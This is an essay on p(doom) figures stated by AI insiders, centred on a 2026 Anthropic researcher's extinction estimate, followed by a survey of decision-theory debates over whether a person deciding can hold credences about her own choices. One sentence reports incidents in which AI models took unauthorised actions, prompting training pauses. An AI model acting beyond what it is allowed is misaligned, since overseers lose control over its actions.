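# Probabilities of AI catastrophe held by people whose choices help decide it

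## What it means to state a probability of something one helps to decide

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often state a probability that the technology will cause a catastrophe. This probability is informally called p(doom). In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) describes it as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that speakers mean different events by "doom". Some mean only human extinction, while others would also count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

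Some of the people who state these probabilities run AI companies, lead research inside them, or write the rules that bind them, so their decisions will help determine how likely a catastrophe is. The meaning of such a probability depends on whether it already allows for what the person stating it will do. Weather forecasts don't have this ambiguity, because forecasters have no influence over the rain.

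### The statement of September 2026

The figure that brought p(doom) to a wide public came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about four months at Anthropic after working at OpenAI, resigned and posted on X accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. He also stressed that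 present models carry a low risk, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors.

Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Several well-placed people sided with Hubinger. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Semafor reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio.

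Others were scornful or suspicious. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's warning. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts shocked her and that some of this could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock market debuts. GDN Online carried her remarks, including a plea to investors to stay away. Anthropic itself later gave investors a version of the warning. In October, Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reported that the company's prospectus said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

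In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treats the estimate as a threat. He reads it as an announcement by a company's employees that they are building something they take to be a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping. The posts he quotes contain no such refusal to stop, so he overstates his case. But his reading is understandable, because when people put odds on a harm their own employer might cause, listeners want to know why the employer doesn't lower the odds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes the same point by imagining Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

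Anthropic has some control over the outcome. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. Nolan also reported that on 28 August OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. So these companies sometimes hold back and sometimes go ahead. Neither controls its rivals, though, and Marks gave fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason why firms keep building. Hubinger does not run Anthropic, and the choices that are his alone are smaller: what to work on, what to say in public, and whether to stay.

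Hubinger's statement was fairly precise by the usual standards for forecasts. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock requires any prediction to be tied to something objective and to have a deadline. Hubinger's met both requirements, with the death of all humans as the event and ten years as the deadline. Even Interconnects, a newsletter whose author thinks complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, gave him credit for being clear about the event. But he did not say how Anthropic, its competitors and governments would behave during those ten years. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the same week, expected humanity to lose control permanently if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". His forecast thus depends on something that people at OpenAI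 can choose to do or not do.

### Five terms, with a taxi

Häggström (2025) gives the example of a taxi with a driver and three passengers approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A passenger who is 90% confident the ship will clear the bridge within five minutes has a credence of 0.9 that it will.

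An option is an act that the person can perform and is now deciding whether to perform. Jumping and braking are options for the driver, but the ship's passing is not.

An outcome, such as a crash or a safe arrival five minutes early, is what results from the chosen option and everything else that happens.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The probability of the deadly crash, D, given the jump, a, is written P(D | a) and is 0.01.

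The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that option. Jumping has a 99% chance of gaining five minutes and a 1% chance of four deaths. If braking has a value of zero, jumping has the higher expected utility only for someone who thinks four lives are worth less than 99 times five minutes, or about eight and a quarter hours.

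That last calculation doesn't include the probability that the driver jumps, because the driver is comparing what would happen under each option. Suppose that a passenger asks, while the driver is still deciding, "How likely are we to die in the next minute?" The answer is 1% if the driver jumps and practically zero if the driver brakes. Giving a single number requires estimating how likely the driver is to jump. Häggström's own next example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. When people ask Altman how likely a catastrophe is, a single number likewise requires an estimate of what he will decide.

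### A laboratory that can proceed or wait

Suppose a laboratory is about to decide whether to train a much stronger model now (option a, "proceed") or hold off until its safety research has caught up (option b, "wait"). Let D be a catastrophe that kills all humans within ten years. Using invented figures, suppose the probability of D is 12% if the laboratory proceeds and 4% if it waits. Some risk remains if it waits because other developers exist and waiting may not fix the problem.

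If the laboratory must do exactly one of these two things, a catastrophe can come about in only two ways: it proceeds and disaster follows, or it waits and disaster follows. The probability of the first is the chance that it proceeds times the risk if it does, and likewise for the second. Adding them gives the total-probability identity:

P(D) = P(D | a)P(a) + P(D | b)P(b)

If the laboratory has a 75% chance of proceeding and a 25% chance of waiting, the probability of the outcome is 0.12 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.10. This 10% is an unconditional probability, meaning it averages over everything that might happen, including what the laboratory may decide. It changes when the chance of proceeding changes, even if nobody learns anything new about the technology. It would fall to 4% if the laboratory's directors became certain to wait and rise to 12% if they became certain to proceed. The range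 across options is the span from the lowest to the highest probability of the outcome as the decision-maker's option varies. Here it runs from 4% to 12%, and the unconditional probability always lies within it.

Going from the parts to the total is easy. Going back is impossible without more information, because very different situations share the same total:

| Chance of proceeding | Risk if it proceeds | Risk if it waits | Overall risk | What waiting does to the risk |
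|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12% | 4% | 10% | lowers it by 8 points |
| 95% | 10.5% | 0.5% | 10% | lowers it by 10 points |
| 10% | 55% | 5% | 10% | lowers it by 50 points |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | nothing |
| 80% | 8% | 18% | 10% | raises it by 10 points |

In the third row, the speaker is fairly sure that the laboratory will hold back, and thinks that going ahead would more likely than not lead to catastrophe. In the fourth row, the laboratory's choice makes no difference, perhaps because a dozen others will train the same model anyway. In the last row, the speaker believes that a less careful rival would take the lead if this laboratory stopped. Coxon attributed roughly this belief to Anthropic's staff, saying they race because they expect no rival to act as responsibly. All five speakers could publish "10%", yet they would disagree about whether the laboratory should wait.

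The overall figure is of little help to the person who has to choose. Suppose, using made-up values for the first row, that a catastrophe counts as −100, a successful model now as +10, and a successful model later as +6. Proceeding has an expected utility of 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.2, and waiting has 0.96 × 6 − 0.04 × 100 = 1.76, so waiting is better. The calculation uses neither the 75% nor the 10%. The overall figure is useful to people outside the laboratory. A foreign government deciding how much to spend on emergency planning needs the 10%, because it cannot make the choice for the directors and has to allow for both possibilities.

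### What the arithmetic leaves open

The identity is a theorem, and nobody in this debate disputes it. There are four disputes about what one may put into it, which speakers and listeners easily confuse with one another.

A journalist who follows the laboratory can easily hold the 75% credence based on the directors' past behaviour. Can a director hold it while still making up her mind? A person's credence that she will take a particular option, held while she is still deciding, is called her option-credence. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that she should not have one at all, a claim known as the crowding-out thesis.

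If Levi is right, the director also cannot derive her 10%, because with P(a) blank the identity gives only a range from 4% to 12%. Nor can she keep the total and disown the credence behind it, since anyone can use her stated figures of 12%, 4% and 10% to calculate that P(a) = (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ (0.12 − 0.04) = 0.75. She may then have to stop talking about the overall risk, or she may be able to get a figure for it in some other way, but that is a separate question from whether she may predict her own choice.

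Even if Levi were wrong, readers of a published figure could still have trouble telling what it assumes about the decision. Three employees of the imaginary laboratory might agree on every number in the first row and still give a pollster three answers: 12% from one who assumes work will continue as planned, 10% from one who averages over the decision, and 4% from one who is describing what a pause would achieve. Hubinger's words fit more than one of these readings. His remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence suggests that he had the present course in mind, but people who say "within the next decade" without conditions normally mean to allow for everything, including changes of course.

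The risk of catastrophe "if the laboratory waits" can also mean two things. It can be the risk one estimates after learning that the laboratory has waited, or the risk that would result from making it wait. Suppose the laboratory tends to wait only when its own tests have turned up something alarming. An outsider who hears that it has waited then has reason to fear that the technology is more dangerous than it seemed, and might put the risk at 7%. Yet a regulator who ordered the laboratory to wait, whatever the tests had shown, might bring the risk down to 4%.

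## The betting arguments against probabilities for one's own options

Levi credited the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with helping to lead him towards the crowding-out thesis. Spohn had been comparing mathematical models of how people choose. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), he wrote that an adequate model "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". (A subjective probability is a credence.) He exempted only trivial cases, such as the probability of 1 that someone does a thing given that she does it.

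Spohn used "act" to mean something that the model treats as completely under the person's control. Walking to the station is an act in a model that ignores possible obstacles, but not in one that follows every step, since the walker can then be unsure of arriving. Spohn knew that people say they are unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He took such a remark to express doubt about circumstances, such as whether the weather will be warm enough or whether anyone will offer the speaker 1,000 marks to do it. He thought the remark was out of place once the speaker has to decide whether to put the shorts on.

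Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that a person in a situation of choice "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero, to options" that she is choosing among. The strong thesis, which is the crowding-out thesis proper, is that she "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them. A laboratory director who is 75% confident that she will decide to proceed violates only the strong thesis.

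Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepted the strong thesis much as Rabinowicz had put it but called the weak one false as worded. One objection, which he called a quibble, was that someone choosing between red and white wine can be certain that she will have one or the other. He also distinguished a probability of 1 from absolute certainty. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, yet other sequences remain possible. An option might likewise have probability 0 and still be open. Levi's corrected weak thesis therefore requires only that the person regard each of her options as a serious possibility, which means it is consistent with everything she fully believes. His argument for the strong thesis depends on this requirement.

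### Spohn's bet

Both Spohn and Levi measured credences in the traditional way, through bets. Suppose a ticket costs C and pays S if some proposition is true. If a person is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price, the price is fair for her, and her betting rate for the proposition is C/S. In Rabinowicz's example, someone who thinks 90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 200 has a betting rate of 90/200, or 0.45. If her credence is also 0.45, she expects to break even, because a 45% chance of gaining 110 balances a 55% chance of losing 90. She will buy such a ticket for less than 45% of its payout and refuse to pay more.

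Now the ticket is a bet on her own choice. She is deciding whether to go to the cinema (A), which is worth 10 to her, or stay at home (B), which is worth 12. A friend offers her a ticket on A that costs 2 and pays 5. If she buys it and goes, she gains 3, which makes the cinema worth 13, so she buys the ticket and goes. If the friend had instead offered a ticket that costs 0.3 and pays 1.5, she could have gained only 1.2. The cinema would have been worth 11.2, still less than staying at home, so she would have refused the ticket and stayed at home.

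No betting rate fits this behaviour. Buying a ticket that costs 2 and pays 5 implies a rate of at least 0.4, but refusing one that costs 0.3 and pays 1.5 implies a rate of at most 0.2. The ticket she refuses has the better odds, since it returns five times its price instead of two and a half times. She ignores the odds and considers only whether the net gain exceeds 2, which is how much she prefers staying at home. She would even buy a ticket that costs 1,000 and pays 1,003, though for any ordinary event that would be sensible only if she were almost certain of it. Spohn concluded that if credences are what people reveal by the odds they accept, people have none for their own acts.

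Spohn used a film example himself in a later book. He would go to see a film if someone paid him 30 marks but not if they paid him 5, whatever he had to pay if he failed to go. Marion Ledwig, in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, objects that it is unrealistic to ignore the penalty. If missing the film would cost her 10,000 marks, she would turn down the 30, because something might stop her from getting there. Spohn can answer that her trip to the cinema is then not completely under her control, and so isn't an act in his sense. This reply saves his argument but limits it to acts that are completely under the agent's control, and Ledwig complains that he never justified assuming such control. Many decisions, including most of those that a company's directors make, are decisions to attempt something that might not succeed.

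Rabinowicz objects that even if the woman is sure that going to the cinema is entirely up to her, she may not be sure that she will decide to go once she has bought the ticket, because betting on an act is different from deciding to do it. To be sure of following through, she has to be sure that she will act rationally. But if she is sure of that, and can work out that going is the rational thing to do, then she is certain which option she will take. The weak thesis rules out this certainty, and nobody who defends the strong thesis wants to give up the weak one.

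Rabinowicz shows that Spohn's idea does not need the certainty. The woman thinks it improbable that she will go to the cinema until the friend offers her a gain of 3, and then she thinks it probable. The offer has changed the credence it was supposed to measure. But this version applies equally to a film next week, since a ticket bought today would also give her a reason to go then. This is a problem because Levi, at least, did not want to deny that people can predict their later choices. Rabinowicz considers a way out, in which the woman forgets the ticket as soon as she has bought it. That would work for next week's film, but she has no time to forget if she makes the choice together with the bet.

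He therefore concedes that if a credence is just a betting rate, a person who is deciding has no credences for her options. But he thinks this is a reason not to equate the two, because the equation fails whenever a bet affects the outcome it is about. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), by Alan Hájek, gives an example that involves no choice. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he held a ticket that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would still be awake at 5 a.m., trying to sleep. The ticket would make him much less confident, but nobody would infer that he had no credence about falling asleep before he held it.

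Rabinowicz describes a wager that could in principle reveal an option-credence without disturbing it. The woman agrees on a price for a ticket on A, and the other party then decides whether she must buy the ticket or sell it. Because she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no new reason to go or to stay. Suppose the ticket pays 10 and her credence in A is 0.6. At a price of 5, she would gain 1 on average by buying and lose 1 by selling. At a price of 7, the reverse is true. If she judges the agreement by its worst case, she will accept only a price of 6, which is 60% of the payout and matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance of what the other party wants is very rare, and the worst-case rule he borrows is controversial.

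How much Spohn's argument proves depends on what one takes a credence to be. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the betting approach to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would choose. They agree that Ramsey's model has no room for option-credences, since a gamble on one's own present choice only adds a reward to that choice. But they show that the model is easy to extend. Suppose a man's phone assistant keeps a running estimate of what he will do, based on his past purchases and restaurant bookings. If the assistant's estimates are used wherever he has none of his own, the man and the assistant together have credences about his present options. Liu and Price think many people on either side of this dispute are arguing about terminology. They seem to be right about the betting argument, since Spohn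 shows that there are no betting rates for options, and this rules out credences only if credences are defined in terms of betting.

### Levi's argument that choice would have nothing to exclude

Levi also used a bet on the person's own choice, but he put it on the option she prefers, and he was after a different difficulty. Suppose the friend's ticket now pays 5 if the woman stays at home. She can combine either way of spending the evening with buying the ticket or refusing it, which gives her four options:

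| What she does | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|
| Stays at home with the ticket | 12 + 5 − the price |
| Stays at home without it | 12 |
| Goes to the cinema with the ticket | 10 − the price |
| Goes to the cinema without it | 10 |

If the ticket costs less than 5, buying it and staying at home is the best of the four options. At exactly 5, she does equally well with or without the ticket. So she will pay up to the full payout, and her fair betting rate for staying at home is 5/5, or 1.

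If her credence equals her betting rate, she must be absolutely certain that she will stay at home, so going to the cinema is no longer a serious possibility for her. By Levi's weak thesis, only serious possibilities can be options, so staying at home is the only option left. The same happens with three options when two tie for best. She would pay the full payout for a ticket that wins if she takes either of those two, so she must be certain that she won't take the third. In every such case, the options that remain are exactly the acceptable ones.

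A rule such as "choose the option with the highest expected utility" would then have no options to exclude. Levi found this unacceptable because people need rules of choice to identify options that they could take but shouldn't. He kept the rules and the weak thesis, and gave up the assumption that the woman has credences for her options.

Levi's conclusion is milder than his slogan, since he explicitly declined to call credences about one's own options incoherent. Someone can have them and obey the laws of probability, but they are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He ruled out treating one number as both a credence about one's choice and a fair betting rate for it. On this view, a director who says, halfway through her deliberations, that her laboratory has a 75% chance of proceeding hasn't contradicted herself, but she can't use that number in making the decision.

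Something close to Levi's bet happened in public on 30 October 2025. Users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words the management of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would say on its quarterly earnings call. At the end of the call, Brian Armstrong, its chief executive, said he had been "a little distracted" by tracking the market, as DL News reported. He then closed with "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", which Fortune (2025) reported were words that people had bet on. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the amount at stake at $84,000.

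Suppose Armstrong himself had been able to buy a ticket that paid a dollar if he said "Web3". He could say it with almost no effort, so he would have made a profit at any price below a dollar. His betting rate would have been 1 even if, an hour earlier, he would have thought he was very unlikely to say the word. The traders couldn't choose what he said, so the prices they paid could reflect real estimates of it. The same difference would arise in a market on whether an AI laboratory will start training its next model. An outsider's bid could reflect a forecast, while a bid from the director who decides would mostly reflect how much she stood to gain.

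### Where Levi's argument can be resisted

Rabinowicz objects to the step from the combined option to the betting rate. The woman's willingness to stay at home and buy the ticket doesn't imply that she is willing to buy the ticket by itself. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is happy to swerve into another lane and accelerate at the same time. If the motorist has any doubt about swerving, accelerating is a terrible idea. Similarly, the ticket costs 5 and pays at most 5, so the woman would be foolish to buy it if she has any doubt about staying at home.

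Levi replied that his example rules out such a doubt, because "stay at home and buy the ticket" is one of her options, and an option is something she will carry out if she chooses it. To consider the ticket by itself, one has to imagine a woman who is not choosing how to spend her evening. She can have a credence about where she will end up, but she is not deliberating, so her prediction cannot interfere with deliberation.

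This is a fair defence of the example, but if the woman controls both the bet and the evening, she is willing to pay 5 because she can make the ticket win, so her willingness isn't evidence that she was certain of anything. Levi says almost the same when he writes that her betting rate does not reveal a degree of belief while she is deciding. He and Rabinowicz therefore largely agree about the bet, but they disagree about whether she can have a credence that no such bet reveals. Hájek adds that Levi was not consistent in tying credences to betting. Elsewhere Levi rejected a well-known betting argument about how people should revise their beliefs, arguing that they would foresee the losses and decline the bets.

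Hájek also objects to nearly every other step of the argument. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about herself is never that good. Even if she were certain, she might not yet know which option is rational. People deliberate largely to find that out, and until they do, options that will turn out to be bad remain serious possibilities. Levi might answer that an ideally rational agent sees at once which option is best. Hájek replies that such an agent doesn't deliberate, because her rationality leaves no room for it.

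This objection matters most for decisions about AI. Levi's example works because the woman already knows that staying at home is worth 12 and the cinema 10, so she has very little left to think about. A board still arguing over how to interpret its safety test results has much more to settle. Its members may all be sure that they will choose whatever proves best, yet have no idea which option that will be.

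Hájek also denies that certainty removes an option. He can be certain that he will order the red wine and still be able to order the white. Levi, by contrast, counted an option as available only if the person's own beliefs leave it open. Rabinowicz calls this restriction controversial but grants it for the sake of argument. Without it, the woman who is certain she will stay at home can still go out, so the rule of choice still has an option to exclude.

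Rabinowicz charges that when two options are equally good, Levi's reasoning would give each a betting rate of 1, which is absurd because only one can happen. Levi agrees that this would be absurd but denies that his reasoning implies it. He writes that only the ticket on "one or the other" is worth its full payout, and that the tie doesn't determine what a ticket on either option alone is worth. Hájek gives the example of a diner who likes red and white wine equally and may toss a fair coin to decide. He argues that she then surely ought to have a credence of ½ in each, although she still has a genuine choice to make.

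### Whether option-credences do any work

Spohn also had an argument that doesn't involve bets. People choose the act they like best, he wrote, "be its probability as it may". The laboratory's directors, for instance, had no use for the 75% when they compared proceeding with waiting, so on this argument there is no reason to attribute it to them. Spohn told Rabinowicz he thought it was this argument that made the strong thesis so plausible, and Levi also relied on it.

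One reply is that a credence can exist without affecting any choice. Rabinowicz points out that someone may have had good evidence last week about what she would choose today. She still has that evidence when she starts to deliberate, and he sees no reason for her to discard the estimate if it does no harm. It might even save her some effort, since she can spend less time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to take. Hájek borrows a comparison from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In the standard theory, a person's preferences between events beyond her control also have no effect on her choice, yet nobody concludes that she has no such preferences.

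James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, takes a position between the two camps. In causal decision theory, a person ranks acts by what they would bring about, ignoring whatever else they might be a sign of. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

Here each K is a full hypothesis about how the things she cares about depend on what she does, P(K) is her credence in it, and u(A, K) is how good it would be to do A if K were true. P(A) does not appear, so Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, denies that the theory forces anyone to predict her own acts. He agrees with Spohn that such predictions never justify an act, but he keeps them because he thinks they help explain how a decision causes behaviour. A person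 who sees an act as under her control believes that deciding on it will lead to her doing it. In Joyce's view, she cannot reach a decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding and, along with them, credences about the act.

P(A) can still enter the formula indirectly, because her credence in K may depend on what she expects to do. The standard illustration is Death in Damascus, a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down a place, based on a very good prediction of where the man will be. If the man is inclined to stay, he has reason to think Death will be in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better. But once he inclines towards Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there.

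Brian Skyrms proposed in 1990 to treat deliberation as a series of small revisions. At each stage the person works out the value of every option from her present credences, including her credences about which option she will take. She then compares each option with the status quo, which is the average value of her options weighted by how likely she thinks she is to take them. She raises her credence that she will take any option worth more than the status quo and lowers it for any option worth less. In one version of the rule, which Joyce sets out, her new credence in an option is her old credence multiplied by the option's value and divided by the value of the status quo.

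To see how this goes in Damascus, suppose that surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and that Death predicts correctly nine times out of ten wherever the man goes. If p is the man's credence that he will stay, his credence that Death will come to Damascus is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Staying is worth 10 times the chance that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing is worth 10 times the chance that Death is in Damascus. Let him start out 70% confident of staying:

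| Stage | Credence that he stays | Credence that Death comes to Damascus | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.66 | 3.40 | 6.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 4.63 | 5.37 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 4.93 | 5.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.99 | 5.01 |

At the start, the status quo is worth 0.7 × 3.40 + 0.3 × 6.60 = 4.36. His new credence in staying is therefore 0.7 × 3.40 ÷ 4.36, or about 0.55. The revisions shrink until he is evenly divided between the options. Each is then worth 5, so knowing his own leanings gives him no reason to revise them again.

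Without option-credences, the man couldn't arrive at a credence about where Death will be, and so would have no values to compare. In 2008 Frank Arntzenius built a theory on this idea, called deliberational decision theory. As Hájek describes it, deliberation ends when the option-credences stop changing, and a person can rationally end up with a "mixed" decision, such as half for Damascus and half for Aleppo. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), Benjamin Plommer objects that in many cases of this type the proposal relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities, and he tentatively prefers an alternative of Joyce's.

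In that alternative, a person should act on her calculated values only after taking in all the available evidence about what her acts would cause, which can include evidence about what she is likely to do. Once further reflection changes nothing, she may take any option that still has a positive probability, so the man may stay or go. Joyce adds that information about one's own likely acts matters only when it bears on what those acts would cause, which it usually does not. Spohn's claim therefore holds for most everyday decisions, such as choosing a wine or a film, which are unlike meeting Death.

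Levi might deny that Death in Damascus is a decision problem, as he did with Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the chooser's act. He argued that such problems require probabilities for the chooser's own options, and that if deliberation crowds out prediction they "are not proper decision problems". Anyone who finds the man's predicament intelligible will see this as a reason to doubt that deliberation crowds out prediction. Although the case is fictional, people do face choices in which their own inclination is evidence about their situation.

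It is also unclear which probability the person should end up with. Joyce discusses Andy Egan's case of a man deciding whether to shoot a king. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. About 30% of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss, and 70% of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. At first, shooting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But the more the man leans towards shooting, the more reason he has to suspect that he has the lesion, and his deliberation settles only when he thinks this is 50% likely. If he holds fixed how strongly shooting indicates the lesion, he ends up with a credence of 0.6 that he will shoot. If he holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, he ends up with 0.4. Joyce leans towards 0.4 but admits he has no principled argument against 0.6.

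Joyce also doubts that a person's final credence in an option is a forecast. He says these credences are predictions during deliberation, but at the end they measure how strongly the person is drawn to each act. A man who ends with a credence of 0.4 that he will shoot will believe that people with his motives shoot 40% of the time, but he need not believe that there is a 40% chance that he will.

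## Whether a person deciding has evidence about her own choice

The betting arguments do little to persuade anyone who doesn't equate credences with betting rates. Other defenders of the crowding-out thesis argue that a credence should follow the evidence, and that a person who is still deciding either has no evidence about what she will choose or cannot use the evidence she has.

### Ramsey's "ultimate contingency"

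The idea goes back to Ramsey's 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he considers someone who asks what will happen if she does a certain thing. She wants to discover the result, but not whether she will do the thing, because she can make that true or false herself. Ramsey concluded that she could have a degree of belief in the result given the act without having a definite one in the act itself. On this view, a laboratory director could put the risk of catastrophe at 12% if she proceeds and 4% if she waits, without assigning any probability to her proceeding.

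Ramsey also held that a person's present choice gives her no evidence about the past, though it can give evidence to other people. "In a sense," he wrote, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency." If the director orders her laboratory to wait, her staff may infer that the safety tests went badly, but she can't learn this from her own order, because she saw the results before giving it.

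Hájek reconstructs the argument Huw Price built on this remark as follows. Your credences should reflect your evidence, and while you are deliberating you have no evidence about how you will choose, so you should have no credence about how you will choose. Price was disagreeing with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who thought that such evidence exists but that the person acting should ignore it. In 2012 Price gave a different reason, that the person deciding has a special authority over what she will do. This authority "trumps" any mere prediction and leaves it unjustified.

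A forecast of someone's choice may be well supported even if she could prove it wrong. Suppose an adviser tells the director that she is going to proceed. If she has no wish to spite him, he is probably right, and she can know that as well as he does. She could still prove him wrong by waiting, whereas nobody can prove a weather forecaster wrong by deciding to. This difference makes it appealing to think that she has no evidence about her own choice.

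Hájek objects that people do have evidence about their own choices, such as what they chose in similar situations before and what people like them tend to choose. They can also notice a slight inclination, which he calls a "tickle", before anyone else could detect it. So the person deciding usually has better evidence than any onlooker. If her authority did override other evidence, he argues, the onlookers should give up their credences rather than the person deciding, since they lack that authority.

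Hájek also doubts that someone without evidence must be without a credence. A walker in the middle of a maze may know nothing that favours left over right, and can reasonably start by giving each a probability of ½. He thinks Ramsey would have let people start with probabilities that rest on no evidence. In his remark, Ramsey claims only that a person's act gives her no evidence about the past, which is not obviously the same as claiming that the past gives no evidence about her act.

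Hájek is right that a person deciding can have evidence about her own choice, since a director who has approved nine of the last twelve training runs has evidence about whether she will approve the thirteenth. Price's position is then only a claim about how she may use that evidence. Price later suggested that a person deciding can have option-credences but that they are "muted", meaning that they don't guide her decision as other credences do. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, though he wonders what is left of a credence that no longer plays that role.

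### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce, who defends option-credences, agrees that they are unlike other credences. A director may be sure in the morning that she will decide to wait and sure by noon that she will decide to proceed, although she has learned nothing new and has only thought harder about her reasons. If she changed her opinion about the weather in this way, she would be irrational.

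Joyce explains the difference by arguing that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. Believing that it will rain doesn't make it rain. But suppose the director will proceed if she becomes convinced that she will proceed, and will wait if she becomes convinced that she will wait. Then whichever belief she adopts will be true, and she knows this in advance. The philosopher David Velleman calls this "epistemic freedom". In Joyce's account, as proceeding comes to look better, she grows more confident that she will decide to proceed, and once she is certain, she has decided. Growing more confident for that reason would be wishful thinking if her confidence had no effect on what she did.

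Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, used this idea against Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey had come to think that people in Newcomb's problem aren't making free choices, because they have so much evidence linking their acts to what the predictor has already done. Joyce replied that a person who is deciding can create new evidence about her act, which outweighs those earlier correlations. He called the general principle the Evidential Autonomy Thesis, which holds that someone who sees herself as free while deciding doesn't have to make her beliefs about what she will do match her earlier evidence.

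In a footnote, Joyce limits the thesis to acts that the person is deliberating about now and that she thinks depend entirely on her decision. A director's vote at today's board meeting meets both conditions, but the laboratory's training of the model doesn't if it also requires other votes and a delivery of chips. So even Joyce would expect the director to follow the evidence like anyone else about most of what determines the risk of catastrophe.

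Self-fulfilling beliefs may also not be exempt from earlier evidence. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence on each side, one stating that the coin landed heads and the other that it landed tails. The sentence that lands face up is true because it landed face up. But someone who knows the coin is biased has good evidence beforehand about which sentence will land face up. So Joyce needs to explain why a person deciding may disregard her own bias when someone watching the coin may not disregard the coin's.

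### When "will I?" turns into "should I?"

Liu and Price look for the explanation in how people find out what they think. To say whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, a woman searches her memory, but to say whether she believes it is raining now, she looks out of the window. Philosophers call this "transparency" because she looks through the question about her mind to one about the weather.

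The philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of knowing one's own mind. A person can study the evidence about herself, as she might study a stranger, or she can know her own mind by making up her mind. He thinks this applies to actions as well as beliefs. When she asks "What am I going to do now?", she normally answers by working out what she has most reason to do. Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Heart of DARCness* that while she is making up her mind in this way, she cannot also study herself as a stranger would. They think this is the correct part of the crowding-out thesis.

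Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast who keeps predicting that he will order toast the next day and then doesn't. The exasperated owner finally asks him whether he will have toast this morning, and whether he expects to order it. Her second question seems only to repeat the first. This may be because he can't think about two things before breakfast, or because his expectations are changing too quickly to be worth reporting. A phone that predicted his orders could avoid these problems. But Liu and Price think the phone's forecast still wouldn't be his answer, because he is responsible for his order and the phone isn't.

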